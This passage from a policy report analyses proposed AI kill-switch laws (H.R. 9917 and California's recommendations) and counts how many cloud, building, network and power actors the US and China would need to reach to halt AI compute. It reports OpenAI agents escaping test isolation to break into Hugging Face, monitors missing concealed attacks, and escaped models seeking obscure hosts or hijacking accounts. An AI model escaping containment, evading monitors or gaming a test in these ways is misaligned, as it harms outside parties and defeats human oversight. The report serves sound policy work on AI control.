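Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance by auditing the company, inspecting its sites or examining its data. These requirements do more than most shutdown rules to prove that a halt took place, though the proof would go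 to the US government and not to a foreign one.

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours might wait a week for a decision. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no test for when the company may restart the system.

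Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. The maximum penalty for one day of defiance is roughly 14 times the largest fine in China's Cybersecurity Law for failing to carry out an emergency plan. The attorney general could also sue, which might be quicker than waiting for fines to accumulate.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July breach

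The bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors used the breach to argue for the bill, but they had apparently written it with other cases in mind, and it is poorly suited to the breach.

| Test in the bill | Facts of the breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing | Two leading OpenAI models, one of them unreleased | Probably, for both |
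| Offered to others | GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to some customers; the research model was not | Only for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| $500 million of revenue in 2025 | OpenAI earned billions, but from earlier models | Only if all its models count together |
| One of the four kinds of incident | Agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet | Probably |
| Outside structured testing | The agents left the test environment, but the test was still running | Disputed |

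Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles: the breach began inside a test, and it involved a model OpenAI had not released. The second may be easier to overcome. If OpenAI's released models made it a covered company, the secretary could argue that its duties applied to every large model it operated, including an unreleased one that drove an attack from inside the company.

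The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The government could argue that Hugging Face's live servers were not a controlled environment, so the agents' actions there were no longer red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that those actions were still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, because the agents were trying to do well on the test. The government probably has the better argument, because the exclusion would otherwise protect a company whose test harmed outsiders. But a lawyer advising OpenAI in July could reasonably have concluded that the company had nothing to report. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

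Even if the bill had applied, it would have changed little. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that it was the source, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. OpenAI had already begun to stop the test. An order followed by an audit might have helped modestly by finding the last version of the research model before July 29.

Starting the 15-day period earlier would have helped only slightly. If OpenAI's staff had treated the June 27 security alert as an incident, the report would have been due on July 12, three days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

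### Newsom's order and the recommendations that followed

On September 18, Governor Newsom signed an executive order directing California's Government Operations Agency to consult the emergency services office, convene national experts and recommend changes to state law within two months. The order did not create a kill switch, but the agency had to consider how to require developers to build a shutdown mechanism, how to have outsiders evaluate their models, and how to widen the range of incidents developers must report. The order also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two new laws on independent AI auditors.

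China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reported that the order cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, as well as agents that had hacked other companies. The order was also a change of position for Newsom, who two years earlier had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

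The state published the recommendations on November 18, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set safety standards and require independent testing both during training and after release. It could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

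The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). H.R. 9917 is broader in one respect, because under it the federal secretary could give an order to a company that was already cooperating. The narrower power would have been of little use in July, when OpenAI was slow because it did not know what its agents were doing.

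The proposed reporting rule might have helped more. California now gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The recommendations would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. A report within 48 hours of the June 27 alert would have reached the state ten days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff let the test continue, so the new rule would have to cover escapes that have not yet harmed anyone.

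A state order could reach far beyond California. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the state could give an order to the people who control a model even if its servers were in Texas or Virginia. A company would probably challenge in court whether one state may stop a service for the whole country.

### The case for a federal shutdown power

Congressman Ted Lieu mainly argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The order to Anthropic supports his argument, because its legal basis was doubtful and the company had no clear way to appeal. Several AI safety campaign groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, back the bill.

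Evidence also supports making companies build the means of shutdown in advance. Perez analyzed 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. When someone might have stopped an AI agent but did not, the missing element was mostly technical ability, while for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal or institutional. The proportions are rough because Perez used two language models to classify the incidents, but they suggest that a power to order shutdowns would achieve little against agents unless companies had already built a working way to carry them out.

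### Objections to the bill

One objection is that officials could abuse the power. A political appointee would decide whether to shut down a company's most valuable product, after consulting two other appointees of the same president. A shutdown order would be a stronger way to punish a company than the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. An official looking for a pretext might find one because hiding a single action from a monitor counts as an incident.

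The bill would still constrain officials more than the export letter did. It lists the grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. But it would leave export law unchanged, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions could send another export letter.

The bill also places its duties on the wrong companies for some emergencies. It covers a firm that sells access to a large model, but not one that only supplies the servers, building, network line or electricity. The mid-sized company in Colgan and colleagues' example, whose agent extorts hospitals, would almost certainly earn too little for the bill to apply. The bill might cover the developer of the underlying model, but that developer could not stop an agent running on another firm's machines. Perez would instead require a shutdown mechanism at every site where someone could halt an agent,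 and would let the government give emergency orders to infrastructure companies.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the current proposals do not make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. The first objection is a little unfair to H.R. 9917, which defines its triggers at some length, though it uses vague terms such as "another high-stakes context". The second is right, because the bill requires a technical capability but no drills. It also does not require companies to name someone who can carry out an order at night or provide a way to check that an order is genuine. California's recommendations are better on testing, because developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

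An order also depends on somebody noticing the incident. According to Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each to test its monitoring. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic had designed the attacks to be difficult, so its monitors may do better in ordinary use. Still, a company cannot report a concealed action that its monitors miss, and the secretary would then have no incident to base an order on.

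TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised a different worry, that a shutdown could come without warning and interrupt the work of businesses that depend on the model. The bill directs the secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it does not provide compensation.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

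H.R. 9917 is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By October 5 it had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. The same deadline applies to two other proposals for emergency powers over AI, S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean.

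Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which should improve the bill's chances of getting a vote. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, so he will help set the agenda. Democrats will also run the Homeland Security Committee, which has to approve the bill.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has called fears about AI a hoax, could veto the AI Kill Switch Act. Some Democrats may also hesitate to give a new shutdown power to his homeland security secretary, who could use it until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

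California could act sooner. Its legislators return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber approved it as an urgent measure. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

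Congress could still override part of what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding new requirements on audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. As introduced, it might block California's 48-hour deadline. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, which would protect the deadline, but she has not yet published the new text. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

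## How many actors each country would have to reach

The AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations both rely on an order to a model's developer. If the developer runs the model itself, reaching that one company may be enough. But if copies are running on rented servers, every cloud company hosting one has to act, and halting all of a country's large-scale AI computing could involve hundreds of companies. The number of companies officials must reach depends more on what has to stop than on which country is stopping it, at least until they act through the networks and the power supply.

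An actor here means an organization whose own staff can carry out a shutdown order. Amazon counts as one actor, however many buildings it has, because its headquarters can instruct the staff in all of them.

### How much computing there is and who owns it

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers building by building, published its first survey of China in September. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 1,000 facilities there, with more than 60 operators and over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It puts United States capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The United States has almost two-thirds of the capacity in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities and 200 companies outside China.

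These totals include ordinary data centers as well as those built for AI, and the Chinese total is uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Goldman Sachs expected China to reach 30 gigawatts in 2025, a quarter more than SemiAnalysis reports for 2026.

Still, the totals limit how many large sites there can be. If "large" means 100 megawatts or more, China could have at most about 240 such sites and the United States about 560, even if neither country had any smaller data centers. The real numbers must be well below that. Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its four AI buildings can supply 286 megawatts to their servers.

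According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, meaning they run very large fleets of servers.

The five companies' 71 percent is a share of the world total, but we can estimate a minimum for their share in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China and the remaining 18 percent elsewhere. If the five companies owned all of that 18 percent and nothing in China, the other 53 points of their 71 would be in the United States, or about three-quarters of the American total. Their real share is probably higher, since other companies own chips abroad too. But the ownership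 and location figures cover slightly different periods, so this is only a rough minimum.

China has much less AI computing power to shut down than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the five American hyperscalers. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also treats all Chinese buyers as one group, so it doesn't show whether chip ownership is as concentrated in China as in the United States.

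### Counts for three kinds of halt

The table shows how many actors would have to obey if officials used only one level. The rented copies of the escaped model are assumed to be running at five cloud companies, in ten buildings in different cities, with lines from two carriers into each building. Entries with "perhaps" are guesses.

| Level | One hosted model, China | One hosted model, US | Rented copies, China | Rented copies, US | All large AI computing, China | All large AI computing, US |
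|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | 1 | None can do it | None can do it | Not enough | Not enough |
| Cloud companies | 1–3 | 1–4 | 5 | 5 | Perhaps dozens | 5 for three-quarters, perhaps dozens for the rest |
| Building operators | Perhaps 10 | Perhaps 10 | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 60 or more | Up to 196 in three regions alone |
| Networks | 3–4 | Perhaps 10 | 3–4 | Up to 20 | 3–4 | Dozens at least |
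| Power suppliers | Up to 3 | Perhaps 10 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | 3, plus on-site plants | Dozens at least |

### One hosted model with a known developer

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. ByteDance developed the model and has its own cloud business, so officials could stop the service by contacting one company. Stopping Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 required action by three more companies, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were reselling it to their own customers.

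Unlike Doubao, several of China's other leading models, including Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, are open, so other companies can host them too. Withdrawing an open model means finding everyone who runs it. The best American models are closed, so the United States may have fewer companies to reach when it needs to withdraw a model.

If the developer did not respond, the next step would be to contact the companies that supply its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in AI processors. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and also from SpaceX, which has taken over xAI. Each developer's three suppliers could therefore cut off most of its computing, but this would also shut down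 all its other models. Google runs its Gemini models mostly on its own chips, so if Google refused, there would be no outside cloud company to contact.

### Copies on rented servers

If copies of the AI are running at five cloud companies, officials in either country need all five to suspend the right accounts. State ownership changes the number of actors they have to reach only if some of the five are clouds run by state-owned telecom carriers, and each carrier would still have to search its own customers' accounts.

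Resale can increase the number of companies a government would have to reach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some processors from smaller AI cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. Microsoft could suspend the account running an escaped model, but if the model had taken control of the machine itself, the smaller company might have to wipe the machine.

If the cloud companies could not find the right accounts, officials would have to stop the ten buildings, which could have up to ten different operators in either country. The network lines from the Chinese buildings would lead mostly to the same three carriers, while those from the American buildings could belong to 20 different companies. At most three grid companies would supply power to the Chinese buildings: State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional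 government and serves western Inner Mongolia, including Horinger. The American buildings could have ten different utilities.

Assuming only five cloud companies is also generous, because an escaped model could rent from small hosts that officials have never heard of. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese towns and counties competing to build data centers. In Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, the first phase of one center provides 15 EFLOPS, about 0.7 percent of the national total in June, and the second phase will double the center's capacity. The small coastal town of Shatian is planning a 100 billion yuan data and computing park on an island. In the United States, the equivalents might be a university's computing cluster or a startup that rents out a few hundred processors.

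### All large AI computing in the country

A government might want to shut down all AI compute to halt the training of more powerful models, which usually takes place at a few large sites. In the United States, the five hyperscalers and a few other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, probably account for most of these sites. A government might also want to stop an escaped model whose location it doesn't know. In that case, reaching only the five hyperscalers would leave up to a quarter of American AI compute on which the model could still be running.

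An order to the leading developers would miss much of the computing in either case. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI business add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 processors in December 2025. Epoch AI thinks these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest serves other purposes, such as running the large AI models that Google and Meta use to choose which ads and posts people see.

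Officials would also need a list of the buildings, and the federal government doesn't have one. In March 2026, the EIA (2026), the federal energy statistics agency, identified 196 companies operating data centers in just three places: Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia with the District of Columbia. Many of them probably have no large AI sites. The agency was starting pilot surveys of data centers' energy use, but companies could decline to answer, according to its April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* reports that the United States, unlike China, does not publish a national figure for AI computing power.

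Beijing has fewer operators to reach than Washington, and its monitoring platforms give it a better idea of where they are. But it would have to keep its list of them up to date, because SemiAnalysis counts another 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with planned completion dates, and Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year.

The *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026) from APPA, the trade association for city-owned and other public utilities, counts 3,371 American electricity providers in 2024. Of these, 329 are power marketers and similar businesses that generally don't run the local lines and could not disconnect a building. The other 3,042 are 1,998 public utilities, 859 cooperatives, 174 investor-owned companies and 11 federal agencies.

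Officials would not have to contact most of the utilities. About two-thirds of the public utilities have 4,000 customers or fewer, while the 174 investor-owned companies serve 66 percent of all customers. Probably only dozens of utilities supply large AI data centers. Officials would not have to contact most of the more than 2,000 US internet access companies either, since most of them serve homes and small businesses. But officials would need the list of buildings to be sure which utilities and network companies to contact.

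### Several routes into one building

Different companies often own different parts of the same site. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity, nearly 5 gigawatts, and rents almost all of it. The state carriers own about a third of the country's data-center capacity, far more than their 12 percent share of AI computing, because they rent so much space to others.

Suppose some of ByteDance's chips are in a hall it rents from China Telecom near Horinger. Officials could order ByteDance to stop its computing job, China Telecom to switch off the hall, the carriers to cut the lines, or Inner Mongolia Power to cut the electricity. Only ByteDance is private, so Beijing would have three state-owned alternatives if the company stalled. At Huawei's own campus nearby, state-owned companies could cut only the lines and the power, and Cottier and Bye saw backup generators in satellite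 images that could keep the campus running without grid power.

American sites can involve just as many owners. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the site, Oracle runs the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI notes that outside investors sometimes own part of a data center through a joint venture, and that a technology company may have pledged its chips as security for a loan. Investors and lenders can't shut down the chips, but they could challenge a shutdown order in court if it cost them money.

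Officials can usually act faster by going first to the tenant rather than the landlord. GDS and VNET, the two US-listed Chinese data-center landlords, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026. Officials who went through landlords would therefore have to reach many of them to shut down compute that ByteDance could shut down itself.

### The arithmetic of compliance

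The number of actors matters because the halt can fail if even one of them does not comply in time. If *N* actors must all comply, and each does so in time with probability *q* independently of the others, the chance that they all do is *q*^*N*.

| Actors who must all comply | Each is 95% reliable | Each is 99% reliable | Each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (China's main carriers) | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
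| 5 (the American hyperscalers) | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 60 (data-center operators in China) | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 196 (operators in three US regions) | Under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |

If each actor is 99 percent reliable, a halt through three carriers almost always works, while one through 60 building operators fails nearly half the time. A halt through 60 operators has a 95 percent chance of success only if each operator fails no more than about once in 1,200 emergencies. That would be hard to achieve, because each company has to answer the phone at night, believe the caller and find the right switch.

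Alternative routes improve the odds of stopping every site, because only one route has to work at each. If each route works with probability *q*, the chance of stopping a site with *k* routes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With 60 sites and one 90 percent reliable route per site, the chance of stopping all 60 is about 0.2 percent. A second such route raises the chance of stopping each site to 99 percent and the chance of stopping all 60 to 55 percent. A third raises the chance of stopping all 60 to 94 percent.

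China's state ownership may help most when a site's private tenant does not cooperate, because officials could also stop the site by cutting its network lines or its power. Neither is a full substitute for an order to the tenant, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

### Why the actors would not decide independently

The formula assumes that companies would fail independently of each other, which is a poor assumption. If the order looked forged, every company would hesitate, and if an attack took down the telephone network, none of them would get the call. American companies might all wait for the same judge to rule. Companies also watch each other. China's chatbot developers all turned off photo questions during the 2025 college entrance exam, when each could see that its rivals were doing the same.

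Such links can change the result a lot. If the 60 operators, each 99 percent reliable, always acted alike, they would all comply 99 percent of the time, however many there were. If no two ever failed at the same time, they would all comply only 40 percent of the time. The formula's 55 percent lies between these limits. For three carriers, the limits are 97 and 99 percent, so the assumption of independence hardly matters.

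On average, 0.6 of the 60 operators fail to shut down in each emergency, whether or not their decisions are linked. If they decide independently, one or two often keep running. If they all act alike, usually none keep running, but in one emergency out of a hundred all 60 do.

Whether officials would prefer operators that act alike depends on the purpose of the halt. They would when searching for an escaped model, because a single holdout can ruin the search. A pause in training can still work with one or two holdouts, but not if all 60 operators fail to comply at once.

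China's actors are probably more closely linked. The Party appoints the heads of all three carriers, so all three would most likely obey a clear order from Beijing. If the order never came, for example because officials in Inner Mongolia were still deciding whether to report the problem, all three would fail to act.

The formula also treats every actor as equally reliable. Amazon has engineers on duty all night, while a small landlord may have only a guard and an answering machine. If one of the 60 operators had only a 50 percent chance of responding in time, the chance of a complete halt could not exceed 50 percent, however reliable the others were. An operator missing from the government's list would have almost no chance of responding. An escaped model might also seek out hosts that are obscure and slow to respond, so using the industry's average reliability could overstate the chance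 of a halt.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The number of companies differs most for networks and electricity. In China, three carriers could isolate most large data centers, and three grid companies could cut their outside power. American officials would have to reach dozens of network companies or dozens of power companies, and they would first have to work out which ones. This difference matters most when a model could be anywhere, or when the tenants and cloud companies have already failed to stop it.

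The two countries would have to reach similar numbers of leading developers and cloud providers, and the United States may even have fewer. Its computing power is also concentrated in larger sites. One call to SpaceX could shut down its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye estimate has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus. Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 processors, roughly what all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

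The US government could therefore prepare for much of the problem by keeping a short list of people at the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX who can act at any hour. Making the list would take much less work than mapping the utilities and network companies, but the people on it would still need a lawful order or a good reason to act without one.

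## Chinese and American compute abroad and on the gray market

A government that reached every carrier, cloud company and utility at home would still miss offshore and gray-market compute. Offshore compute is what a country's firms own or rent abroad, where another country's police and courts have authority. Gray-market compute is chips or computing time obtained through smuggling, false end users or other undeclared routes. Gray-market chips may be inside the country but unrecorded. China depends heavily on both kinds of compute. The United States has a great deal of compute abroad, but American companies own much of it.

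### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was renting Nvidia B200 processors in Japan, although US rules bar their sale to China. The processors belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only the year before, according to Benzinga (2025).

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 chips. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, was more cautious, reporting that one large customer gets a "significant portion" of the 15,000 and deals with Datasection through a third party. Barron's found that the chips were meant for Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Asianet Newsable reported that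 Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny that the customer was Tencent.

A B200 does about 2.25 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so 15,000 of them provide about 34 EFLOPS. That is three-quarters of what China Unicom reports for all its AI computing.

If Tencent rented some of these servers to its own cloud customers and one customer was running an escaped model, Datasection could probably act fastest, because it owns the servers and its staff can turn them off. But it may not be able to tell Tencent's customers apart, so it might have to stop all of them. A request to suspend Tencent's account might not match a name in Datasection's records, because Tencent rents through an intermediary. Datasection would also want a government order before cutting off a customer worth more than a billion dollars.

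Tencent could stop the one job and leave the rest running. Beijing would have little trouble getting it to do so, because Tencent's managers and licenses are in China. China's Cybersecurity Law would be a weak basis for the order, since it covers networks inside China and the servers are in Osaka. If a tenant in China stalls or has lost control of its accounts, Beijing can have a state carrier cut the line or a grid company cut the power, but it has no such fallback abroad. Cutting China's international links would make things worse, because it would disconnect Tencent's engineers from the servers while the model kept running.

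The Japanese government has authority over both Datasection and the Osaka building. A Japanese law passed in May 2025 lets the police access and disable computers used in serious cyberattacks, normally with an independent commission's approval. The law might not cover a model that had escaped but attacked nobody. The Japanese government could also give orders to Datasection's headquarters about the Sydney site, but only Australian officials could enter the building there.

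The US government has no direct way to switch off American chips abroad. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and neither the company nor the Commerce Department controls a server after its sale. But US export rules still apply to the chips. Since November 19, 2026, they have required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Datasection also planned a cluster of 5,000 newer B300 chips in Inzai, near Tokyo, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. A company that wants more Nvidia chips has good reason to take a US government request seriously, but the threat of losing future supply is more useful in a dispute that lasts weeks than in an emergency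 that lasts hours.

Only Datasection, which answers to Tokyo, and Tencent, which answers to Beijing, could stop the chips quickly. It would be better to ask Beijing if a single job had to stop, and to ask Tokyo if Tencent had lost control of the machines.

### Chinese leases in Southeast Asia

Much more Chinese offshore compute is in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips there to train their latest models. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. The individual deals vary greatly in size:

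- INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data center.
- ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, through a firm called Aolani Cloud, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). In March, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware, so most of the chips had yet to arrive.
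- Tencent signed a five-year lease with Oracle for about 100,000 chips in several Southeast Asian data centers, worth an estimated $7 billion.

The ByteDance plan alone would provide about 81 EFLOPS, more than China Telecom owns at home.

Oracle canceled the Tencent lease in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026)). Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Both governments can therefore put pressure on an offshore deal, but this lease had not begun, so Oracle did not have to interrupt a customer's work.

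Some Chinese companies own their offshore chips. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony in favor of tighter export controls, describes an apparent gap in US rules after May 2025 that allowed Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore to buy Blackwell chips the firms could not buy at home. The Commerce Department stated on May 31, 2026 that such sales need a license. When a Chinese subsidiary owns the chips, there may be no independent cloud company to contact about a shutdown, only the subsidiary and the building's owner.

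The November rule has made offshore compute harder to map. Long leases should make mapping easier, because the same tenant stays in the same hall for years, but a list of who was using which chips in October would already be out of date. Some sellers now refuse to supply a cloud company that will rent any capacity to Chinese firms, and thousands of B300 chips, many first meant for Chinese customers, have gone up for sale (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia, according to TechnoEdge's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026).

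### American data centers abroad

Everlyn and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis expects Europe, the Middle East and Africa to have about 14 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2026, and Asia outside China about 15. These totals include data centers of all owners, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google run some of the largest fleets in both regions. The US government can reach these three companies' machines through their American headquarters. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable in June, Amazon revoked access worldwide.

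Foreign customers have noticed this power, and American companies have promised to limit it. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Amazon has built a separate European cloud, with a German parent company and staff who live in the European Union, that can keep running if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon. Both companies were responding to fears that Washington would cut Europe off in a political dispute, but these measures would also slow an emergency halt. German officials would have to order the halt themselves, and might want to see the evidence first.

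Host governments have a larger role in the Gulf. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The campus would have about a fifth of the capacity of all China's data centers. The Emirati company G42 is building the first part, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, so Washington could give orders to the operators but not to the landlord or the power company. Washington could also withhold the next year's chips, but that would not stop the ones already running.

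### Whose law applies

The table shows the country whose law most directly reaches each party. US export rules also apply to the American chips in every row.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Building | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection in Osaka | Japan | Japan | China (Tencent, through a third party) |
| Datasection in Sydney | Japan | Australia | China (reportedly Tencent) |
| Aolani Cloud for ByteDance | Country where Aolani is registered | Malaysia | China |
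| A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia | Malaysia, with a parent in China | Malaysia | China |
| Oracle's canceled lease to Tencent | United States | Several Southeast Asian countries | China |
| Datasection near Bangkok | Japan | Thailand | United States |
| An American cloud company in Germany | United States, often with a German subsidiary | Germany | Many countries |

Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* reports that the Bangkok site will have 4,696 B200 chips for an unnamed American customer. American companies also rent offshore from foreign owners, so Washington's position in Bangkok is roughly the same as Beijing's in Osaka.

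In most of the Chinese cases, Beijing has authority over only the customer. That is enough if the customer cooperates and still controls its accounts. An escaped model is most dangerous when it has taken over those accounts, and a shutdown then depends more on the data center's owner and the host government. Washington usually has authority over the owner when an American company runs a data center abroad, so a customer's loss of control would do less to weaken its ability to shut down the compute.

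Chinese firms can also rent computing in the United States. As of May 2026, US law allowed this, and the November rule targets data centers in third countries. Tan thinks Chinese firms mostly prefer those countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. In an emergency, Washington could stop the US rentals more easily than any other computing Chinese firms use abroad.

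### How many chips smugglers have moved into China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from court cases, sellers' offers and company records, and judge how much they have missed. A 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In July 2025, the Financial Times found from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This figure is closer to a minimum because it leaves out deals the reporters could not trace.

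Feith cites a later estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. The later estimate measures computing power over several years, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 estimate, which counts chips.

The share of China's compute missing from ordinary counts is uncertain because estimates of smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips, which would make up about a fifth of the combined total under the low smuggling estimate and almost three-fifths under the high one. Even the median smuggling estimate, about 650 EFLOPS, is more than twice what the three state carriers together reported in June.

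Prosecutors have found only a small part of this. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. If the charges are true, that scheme might account for about a tenth of the median estimate, depending on the type of chip.

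### Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several buyers.

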